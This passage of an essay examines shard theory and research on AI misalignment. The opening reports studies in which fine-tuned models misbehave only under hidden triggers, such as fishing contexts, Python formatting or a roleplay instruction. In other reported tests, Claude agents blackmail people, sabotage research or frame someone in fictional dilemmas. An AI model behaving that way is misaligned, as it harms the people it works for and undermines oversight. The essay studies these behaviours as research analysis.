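Shards are supposed to be active only in some contexts, and Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour that was limited in the same way. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were.

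They found the same pattern with insecure code. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good answers seemed aligned on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the instructions asked for answers as Python code. Further benign training reduced misalignment without quite eliminating it. A model trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good examples still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instructions, ten times as often as without them.

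The trigger can be superficial. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction, but did so almost every time with it. Some also did so when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Dubiński and colleagues call such patterns "conditional personas".

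Good behaviour can be equally local. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which Anthropic's model Claude acts as an agent in a fictional dilemma and can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI resists the temptation, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they rewrote the responses to explain the AI's ethical reasons, and to about 1% when they nearly tripled the amount of this data.

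But training on cases like the tests didn't improve the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model for which Anthropic used the newer methods.

Other training generalised better. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. This lowered misbehaviour in the tests as much as training on the largest set of test-like cases did, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it also improved the audit results. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also helped. In one experiment, these documents and stories about admirable AIs together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to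 19%.

In these experiments, the same good behaviour in a test could come from a narrow change or a wide one. Suppose a model gives blackmail 3 points in a test and sabotage 3 points in an ordinary office task. One kind of training takes away 3 points only when the situation looks like the test, and another takes away 3 points in both the test and the office task. Both kinds lead to the same test results, but after the first, the model still gives sabotage 3 points in the office task.

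Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in a research-sabotage story a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model drew less on the Claude character that safety training had shaped and more on the AIs in its pretraining data, many of them from science fiction. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?".

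Other kinds of training have given different results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AIs before its final stages of training. The model became less aligned in settings that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and it didn't appear in realistic tests of chat and agent tasks. Documents about aligned AIs also made little difference in those tests. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that researchers increasingly need to look inside models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment, and that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on identifying which parts of the context drove a model's decisions.

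Training can also spread behaviour too widely, so not every learned disposition is narrow. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on answers that were appropriate in their original context, then tested them in contexts where the same behaviour was wrong. On questions about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

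### A narrow shard, or part of a wider one?

The model that misbehaves on fishing trips could have a small mechanism that works only for questions about the sea, or a general mechanism for misbehavior that a fish detector switches on. Either would produce the same answers about fishing trips and leave ordinary answers unchanged.

A researcher could test whether two triggers share a mechanism by training one model on both poisonous fish recipes and insecure code. Suppose the model then misbehaves in 20% of answers to questions about the sea and 20% of answers in Python. The researcher would look for the parts of the model that contribute to each and switch them off one at a time. Switching off a fish detector should stop the misbehaviour in answers about the sea and leave the Python rate at 20%. If switching off some other part stops both, the triggers share a mechanism. If no part has much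 effect on both, the model probably has two separate mechanisms, provided the researcher has also tried switching off parts together, in case either of two shared parts is enough to sustain the misbehaviour.

Drake and Eberstadt's removal experiment comes close to this test, but it applied a direction from one model to another instead of testing two triggers in the same model. They also didn't run it in reverse on a code-trained model, where there was much less misbehaviour to remove. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared how narrow training changes a model's activations on its training questions and on unrelated ones. The changes overlapped moderately to highly, which suggests shared machinery. Confirming that would require switching off the overlapping part and seeing whether both kinds of misbehaviour stop.

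The removal should happen after training, because a model that is still learning can compensate. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice, its share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering it along random directions had no such effect. They think the training strengthened the persona to compensate for the steering.

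If the test found two detectors and one shared mechanism, the context criterion would give two shards, because the triggers differ, while the target criterion might give one. To apply Pope and Turner's definition, the researcher would have to decide whether poisoning a fish recipe and leaving a hole in a program are similar lessons. Even without deciding, the researcher would know that removing the fish detector leaves the villainy in place for Python.

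## Which claims of shard theory need a count?

Several of shard theory's claims, like the experiment with the fish detector, don't depend on how many shards there are. We can test whether a claim depends on the count by redrawing the borders between shards without changing the network, then checking whether the claim is still true.

### Claims that stay true when the borders move

The claim that behaviour shifts with context doesn't require a count of shards. For the toddler, it means that juice, a hug and staying put get different total points in different situations. Regrouping the contributions into two shards or twenty doesn't change those totals.

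The claim that past reinforcement predicts which influences are strong does not need a count either. In CHAI's summary, reward both strengthens thoughts and generalises them. In 1920, the psychologists John Watson and Rosalie Rayner studied this kind of generalisation by striking a steel bar behind an eleven-month-old known as Little Albert whenever he touched a white rat. Albert came to fear the rat, and then also a rabbit, a dog, a sealskin coat and a Santa Claus mask with a cotton beard. He was conditioned with a frightening noise rather than reinforced with a reward, but the same reasoning applies. Someone who knew about the rat could have guessed that the rabbit would upset Albert without deciding whether he had one fear of furry things or five separate fears.

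Chan lists another claim of this kind, that an agent's values depend heavily on its early experience. Suppose a learner always picks the option it currently rates highest, and begins by rating two doors at −1 each. The left door hides a reward of 1 and the right door a reward of 5. If the learner happens to try the left door first, its rating for that door rises, and it never tries the right one.

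Turner's claim that trained agents don't pursue reward can be debated without counting shards, because it can be true of an agent with a single influence. One of the maze networks, for example, learned only to go to the corner, although the reward was for reaching the cheese. Chan doubts that the claim will hold for more capable systems. As training covers more kinds of task, fewer substitutes for reward fit every task, so training may favour agents that pursue reward itself.

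Lang reports the view that shards are inactive most of the time. Whether this is true depends on how we divide them. Each of the baby's five juice habits is on in four of the eight contexts. If we join the habits into one shard, it is on in all eight, but if we split each habit into one part for nearer juice and one for farther juice, each part is on in only two. To make the claim testable, a researcher would have to fix a list of units in advance, such as neurons, and measure how many are active at a time.

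The claims that do survive may do so because they aren't very specific to shards. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, compared shard theory with an account of the brain based on AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go. AlphaGo has a network that estimates how good a position is, and shard theory seems to replace this network with shards. But neural networks often learn context-dependent things anyway, so Roger asked what shard theory predicts beyond what we would expect from any neural network. One candidate was that the parts of a sharded network might be bad at reflecting on themselves. Roger thought this was weak because people don't reflect on themselves much either.

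The claim that an agent's tastes follow from what it was rewarded for is still worth testing. But shard theory's advocates could state it without the word "shard", and a critic who doesn't believe in shards could accept it.

### Bargaining depends on who the parties are

Udell makes bolder claims about agents once they become intelligent. Small shards are only triggered routines, but Udell models large ones as players in a negotiation. They can affect each other through their connections, the movements they cause, and their influence on what the brain practises predicting. Udell uses this to explain why someone might alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. A coalition of shards keeps an "alcoholic shard" in check by avoiding reminders of alcohol, until a reminder turns up anyway and the alcoholic shard takes over.

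As with the hidden Oreos, we can explain the pattern without separate parties. Suppose that in the morning a person gives an evening at home 3 points and an evening of drinking none, but in sight of a bar they give drinking 5 points and going home 2. If they can predict this change, they will choose a route with no bars. They would choose the same route whether the 3 points came from one shard for health or from separate shards for health, work and family.

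Bargaining is harder to restate, because the outcome depends on who the parties are. Suppose the toddler has an hour to divide between juice and a hug, and each shard's points are proportional to the time spent on what it favors. John Nash's bargaining solution, a standard model, picks the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. If *j* is the fraction of the hour spent on juice, the juice shard gains 4*j* and the hug shard gains 2(1 − *j*). The product is largest when *j* is ½, so the toddler spends half an hour on each.

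We can also describe the same toddler with the "treat" and "juice-over-hug" shards, which produce the same total points. The treat shard gains 4*j* + 2(1 − *j*) = 2 + 2*j*, and the juice-over-hug shard gains 4*j* − 2(1 − *j*) = 6*j* − 2. Both gains are largest when *j* is 1, so there is no conflict for these shards to bargain over, and the toddler spends the whole hour on juice.

As long as we only added up points, we could use whichever description was more convenient. But if shards bargain, the two descriptions lead to different predictions, so at most one can be right.

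Splitting a shard can also change the result. Suppose two shards, one for writing and one for friends, divide 12 free hours a week. The product of their hours is largest at 6 each. If we split the friends shard into one for conversation and one for laughter, and each gains from every hour with friends, the product is largest at 4 hours of writing and 8 with friends. Weighting each shard by its strength removes this effect, because two half-strength shards together have the same weight as the shard they replaced. Weighted bargaining therefore doesn't require an exact count, but it does require knowing which interests belong to the same party, the same problem as in the toddler example.

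A commenter on a short summary by Udell was sceptical that shards in the brain engage in sophisticated game theory, and doubted that an AI would preserve its values through coalitions of shards. The commenter suggested that a single shard that plans towards goals might preserve them instead, or that many shards might merge into one. But the commenter agreed that shard theory's claims about bargaining, so far as it makes any, are interesting and testable.

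Researchers could test for a circuit that predicts what another influence will do and adjusts its own effect accordingly. Finding one would give them a reason to treat the two as separate that doesn't depend on how anyone prefers to describe them.

### Suppressing a rival

Another of Chan's theses is that "agentic" shards, which pursue a specific goal strategically in all contexts, will end up in control. For example, a health shard might steer someone away from sweet shops. The sweets shard then rarely fires, so reward rarely strengthens it, and it slowly loses influence.

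In Chan's toy model, the agent follows each shard's advice with a probability calculated by applying softmax to the shards' strengths. If the health and sweets shards both have a strength of 1, the agent follows each half the time. When the health shard's strength grows to 5, the agent follows the sweets shard only 1.8% of the time. If we replace the health shard with a diet shard and an exercise shard, each with the health shard's strength, the sweets shard's probability falls from 33% to 0.9%. The percentages depend on the number of shards, but the sweets shard's probability falls in both cases. The claim that one influence can keep another from firing therefore requires us only to tell those two influences apart.

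Whether a shard is agentic can also depend on which habits are counted as part of it. None of the baby's five juice habits works in all eight contexts, so none is agentic by Chan's description. Together they cover all eight, so a single shard containing all five would be at least close to agentic.

There may not even be a subagent that does the suppressing. Kaj Sotala, who has written essays about the mind as a collection of subagents, considers someone whose anger often causes harm. Reward may strengthen a rule that replaces the anger with confusion. It will then look as if a "confusion" subagent wants to block the anger, although only a rule has developed.

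Chan contrasted shards with subagents because shards needn't be rational and some are inactive most of the time. Sotala replied that most of a person's subagents are probably inactive most of the time too, and that "subagent" may not correspond to a natural division of the mind, so the comparison depends on where one draws the boundaries of particular subagents.

In an introduction to the topic for the Alignment Forum, Sotala also allows for a more passive reading, in which a person's conflicting "parts" are sets of beliefs that a single system uses one at a time. Someone torn between drinking and staying sober would then have two sets of beliefs but only one decision-maker. There would be no separate agents to form a coalition, even though the person may feel and behave just as Udell describes.

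### A share of the future

Udell's most hopeful claim is that training might give an AI agent some shards for human values among many "random alien nonsense shards", and that as all of them become smarter, the human-value shards would bargain on people's behalf. Udell thinks that winning even a small fraction of the agent's combined utility function could be worth a great deal, because the agent might control so much.

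A fraction doesn't require a count. If human values have 3% of the total strength, they still have 3% after we divide them into three shards or thirty. But 3% of the strength won't necessarily secure 3% of the resources. Let *h* be the share of resources that goes to human aims, and suppose the agent maximises

0.03*h* + 0.97(1 − *h*).

The best choice is *h* = 0, so people get nothing. If extra resources matter less the more an aim already has, the agent might instead maximise

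0.03 ln *h* + 0.97 ln(1 − *h*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best choice is then *h* = 0.03. Nash bargaining weighted by strength leads to the same answer, provided that a failed bargain leaves both sides with nothing and that the human and alien values are separate parties to begin with.

Several people objected to the optimism on other grounds. One commenter pointed out that an agent might make itself more coherent by erasing some of its desires, including any concern for human flourishing. A defender of the theory agreed that this needed more research, but saw how shards interact as part of the same problem as how they form. Another critic asked what would stop an agent from wasting vast resources on its nonhuman values.

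Pope early on described values as a continuous distribution, which suggests a version of Udell's hope that doesn't involve separate representatives. Pope argued that if values were a definite list, an AI's list would have to match ours almost perfectly. But two distributions can partly overlap, so an AI could be partly aligned.

How much they overlap still depends on how finely we describe them. Suppose a person and an AI each give friendship half of their total weight. If we add up the smaller of the two weights, as we did for the activities of circuits, the overlap for friendship is 0.5. But suppose the person's half consists of 0.4 for honesty with friends and 0.1 for keeping in touch, while the AI's consists of 0.1 for honesty and 0.4 for keeping in touch. The overlap is then 0.2. More detail can lower this number but never raise it, so a rough description may make an AI look better aligned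 than it is.

### Do many shards become one?

Shard theorists also expect an agent's shards to work together better over time. A baby that turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice gets neither, so reinforcement should favour plans that the baby sticks to. Later, the agent may become able to think about its own shards. Turner has sketched a process, which Lang calls a "values handshake", in which shards that can model one another agree to stop competing. They divide the future according to each one's chances of winning a fight, and the agent then acts on a single utility function.

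Turner expects a wide range of minds made of shards to end up maximising some utility function, but considers this a fairly mild claim. We can state part of it without counting shards. A researcher could record how often an agent abandons a plan halfway, or prefers juice to a hug, a hug to a nap and a nap to juice, and see whether these become rarer. But predicting *which* utility function a handshake between shards would produce requires knowing which shards are involved and how strong each one is.

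Udell and Pope see moral philosophy as a negotiation of this kind. In Pope's example, someone's existing shards oppose stealing and killing but don't help with choosing a charity. Utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, does help, but some of its implications for stealing and killing conflict with the old shards. The person searches for such conflicts, then revises utilitarianism, restricts it to new questions or rejects it. A single reasoner testing a theory against a list of intuitions would do the same, so this behaviour is not evidence of separate negotiators.

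The count can change during training, and how it changes depends on what we count. When the baby learns to turn round for juice and then to cry for it, the number of habits rises from one to three, while the number of juice-shards stays at one. If the child later learns to plan well, the old habits may become unnecessary. Lang wonders whether a competent planner would unlearn many of its earlier heuristics and come to care about only a few outcomes. A small change to one of those outcomes could then have an enormous effect on its behaviour.

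Even when everyone agrees that the number of shards has fallen, the count alone doesn't show whether the shards merged or one eliminated another. Suppose someone has a health shard and a sweets shard. The two might merge, so that the person has a good dessert on Saturdays and otherwise eats well. Or the health shard might weaken the sweets shard until the person never wants dessert again. In both cases, two shards have become one. Chan wasn't sure whether to expect shards to seize power or reconcile. The difference would matter a great deal to people if one of the original shards stood for human values.

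### The gap between reflexes and agents

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, complains that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. In Ngo's view, its literal content mostly restates many machine-learning researchers' default assumption that a network is a set of heuristics. Ngo would prefer a version in which heuristics combine into simple subagents, which combine into larger ones, with more goal-directed behaviour at each level. Marvin Minsky described intelligence in a similar way in *The Society of Mind* (1986).

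Pope and Turner's remark that shards are just collections of subshards comes close to this, but Ngo objects to the "just". Ngo thinks the theory's advocates were so determined to deny that agents are rational maximisers that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards. For instance, an ordinary concern for other people's welfare can develop into a commitment to utilitarianism that reshapes someone's whole life.

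Another commenter thought better of shard theory but saw the same gap. The theory starts with shards such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another, but it offers little explanation of how the first kind becomes the second. People already wondered how a bag of heuristics turns into a rational agent, and the commenter complained that shard theory reproduces this mystery inside the agent's head.

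Turner denied ignoring the question, having once written about it in some detail, but agreed that a substantial gap remained. Turner mentioned working on pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan reflectively. Turner also disputed that shard theory was only the default view. To Turner, "a set of heuristics" suggested a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory is about heuristics that chain and interlock to produce intelligence.

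That difference is real, but it concerns how the parts fit together, not how many there are. It also makes separate parties harder to find, because the more the heuristics interlock, the less likely anyone can change one without affecting the others. Ngo's hierarchy has a related difficulty. If reflexes turn into agents gradually, there is no moment at which a new negotiator appears, so anyone who claims that shards bargain has to specify at which level they do.

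### What could replace a count?

A tree of subshards would make the level explicit. Suppose a child has five habits: grabbing juice, turning towards it, crying for it, telling jokes and phoning a friend. A researcher measures how similar the habits are, joins the most similar ones first, and records the similarity at each join.

| Similarity required | Groups | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Each habit alone | 5 |
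| 0.7 to 0.8 | Grabbing and turning; the rest alone | 4 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Grabbing and turning; jokes and phoning; crying alone | 3 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | Grabbing, turning and crying; jokes and phoning | 2 |
| Below 0.1 | Everything together | 1 |

The tree shows two researchers who use "shard" for different levels that they agree about the child. Someone who thinks the parties to a bargain are the two groups at 0.5 can say so, and others can check whether three parties would predict the child's behaviour better. The tree also shows that the division into two holds over half of the scale. But it cannot represent a habit that belongs to two branches, such as crying that brings both juice and hugs. The researcher also still has to choose a measure of similarity and a rule for comparing groups.

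Another option is to count the influences that can be removed independently. Suppose the trash-collecting robot has four circuits. A and B are its interchangeable trash circuits, C sends it back to its charger, and D drives its wheels. Removing both A and B stops the trash collection but not the charging, removing C does the reverse, and removing D stops both. The robot therefore has two independently removable influences, one made up of A and B together and the other of C.

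Because A and B can stand in for each other, the researcher has to remove circuits in combination. This is easy with four circuits, which have only fifteen combinations, but twenty circuits have more than a million. The result also depends on which behaviours the researcher measures. If one circuit handles bottles and another handles paper, someone who measures only "trash" may not notice that they are separate.

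Still, a finding of two is a lower bound that holds however the borders are drawn. Whatever we call the circuits, we can stop the robot collecting trash without stopping it charging, and vice versa. This would be enough to support claims that need only one border, such as the claim that one influence starves another. Turner's group showed half of this with the maze network, where the cheese's pull was the only one they could weaken separately.

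If influences differ greatly in strength, a researcher might prefer an effective number, which gives weak ones less weight. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

Four equal shares give an effective number of 4, while shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Political scientists use this formula to describe how fragmented a parliament is, but they start with an official list of parties, and shard theorists have no such list of influences. If we split the influence with a share of 0.5 into two of 0.25, the effective number rises to 3.9, although nothing about the agent has changed.

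We can reduce this effect by taking similarity into account, as ecologists do when they measure species diversity. The sum then also includes, for every pair of influences, twice the product of their shares multiplied by their similarity. If the two halves are identical and nothing else overlaps, the effective number goes back to 2.6. If the similarity of the halves is 0.5, it is 3.1. However, the measure now relies on the judgments of similarity that made it hard to define a shard.

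The shares also vary with context. If only the juice shard is active in the kitchen and only the friendship shard is active in the park, the effective number is 1 in each place. If the person spends equal time in both places, each shard's average share is 0.5 and the effective number is 2. Both figures are correct, but only the second shows that the person has more than one influence.

A researcher can avoid starting with a list of shards by measuring how variance is spread across directions, as with the characters a language model can play. For the toddler, the researcher would record the total points for each option in many situations, find the perpendicular directions along which the totals vary most, and put each direction's share of the variance into the formula. The calculation uses only total points, so the result is the same whether we describe the toddler with juice and hug shards,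 treat and juice-over-hug shards, or separate juice shards for weekdays and weekends.

The researcher still has to choose which situations to test. Suppose situations with only juice, only a parent, both and neither are equally common. The points for juice have a variance of 4 and those for the hug have a variance of 1, which gives an effective number of about 1.5. If the hug shard were as strong as the juice shard, the number would be 2. But if the researcher tests only situations with both or neither, all the variance lies along one direction, and the number is 1 however strong each shard is. The researcher also has to decide whether to measure points, probabilities or the activations at some layer, and each may give a different number.

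A larger problem is that the measure tracks how choices vary, which may not match the number of influences behind them. It counts two circuits as one if they always give the same points. It can also give too high a count. Suppose an agent wants only juice and gives 4 points to whichever of four directions leads to it. If the juice is in each direction equally often, the variance is spread evenly over three perpendicular axes, so the effective number is 3 even though the agent has one goal.
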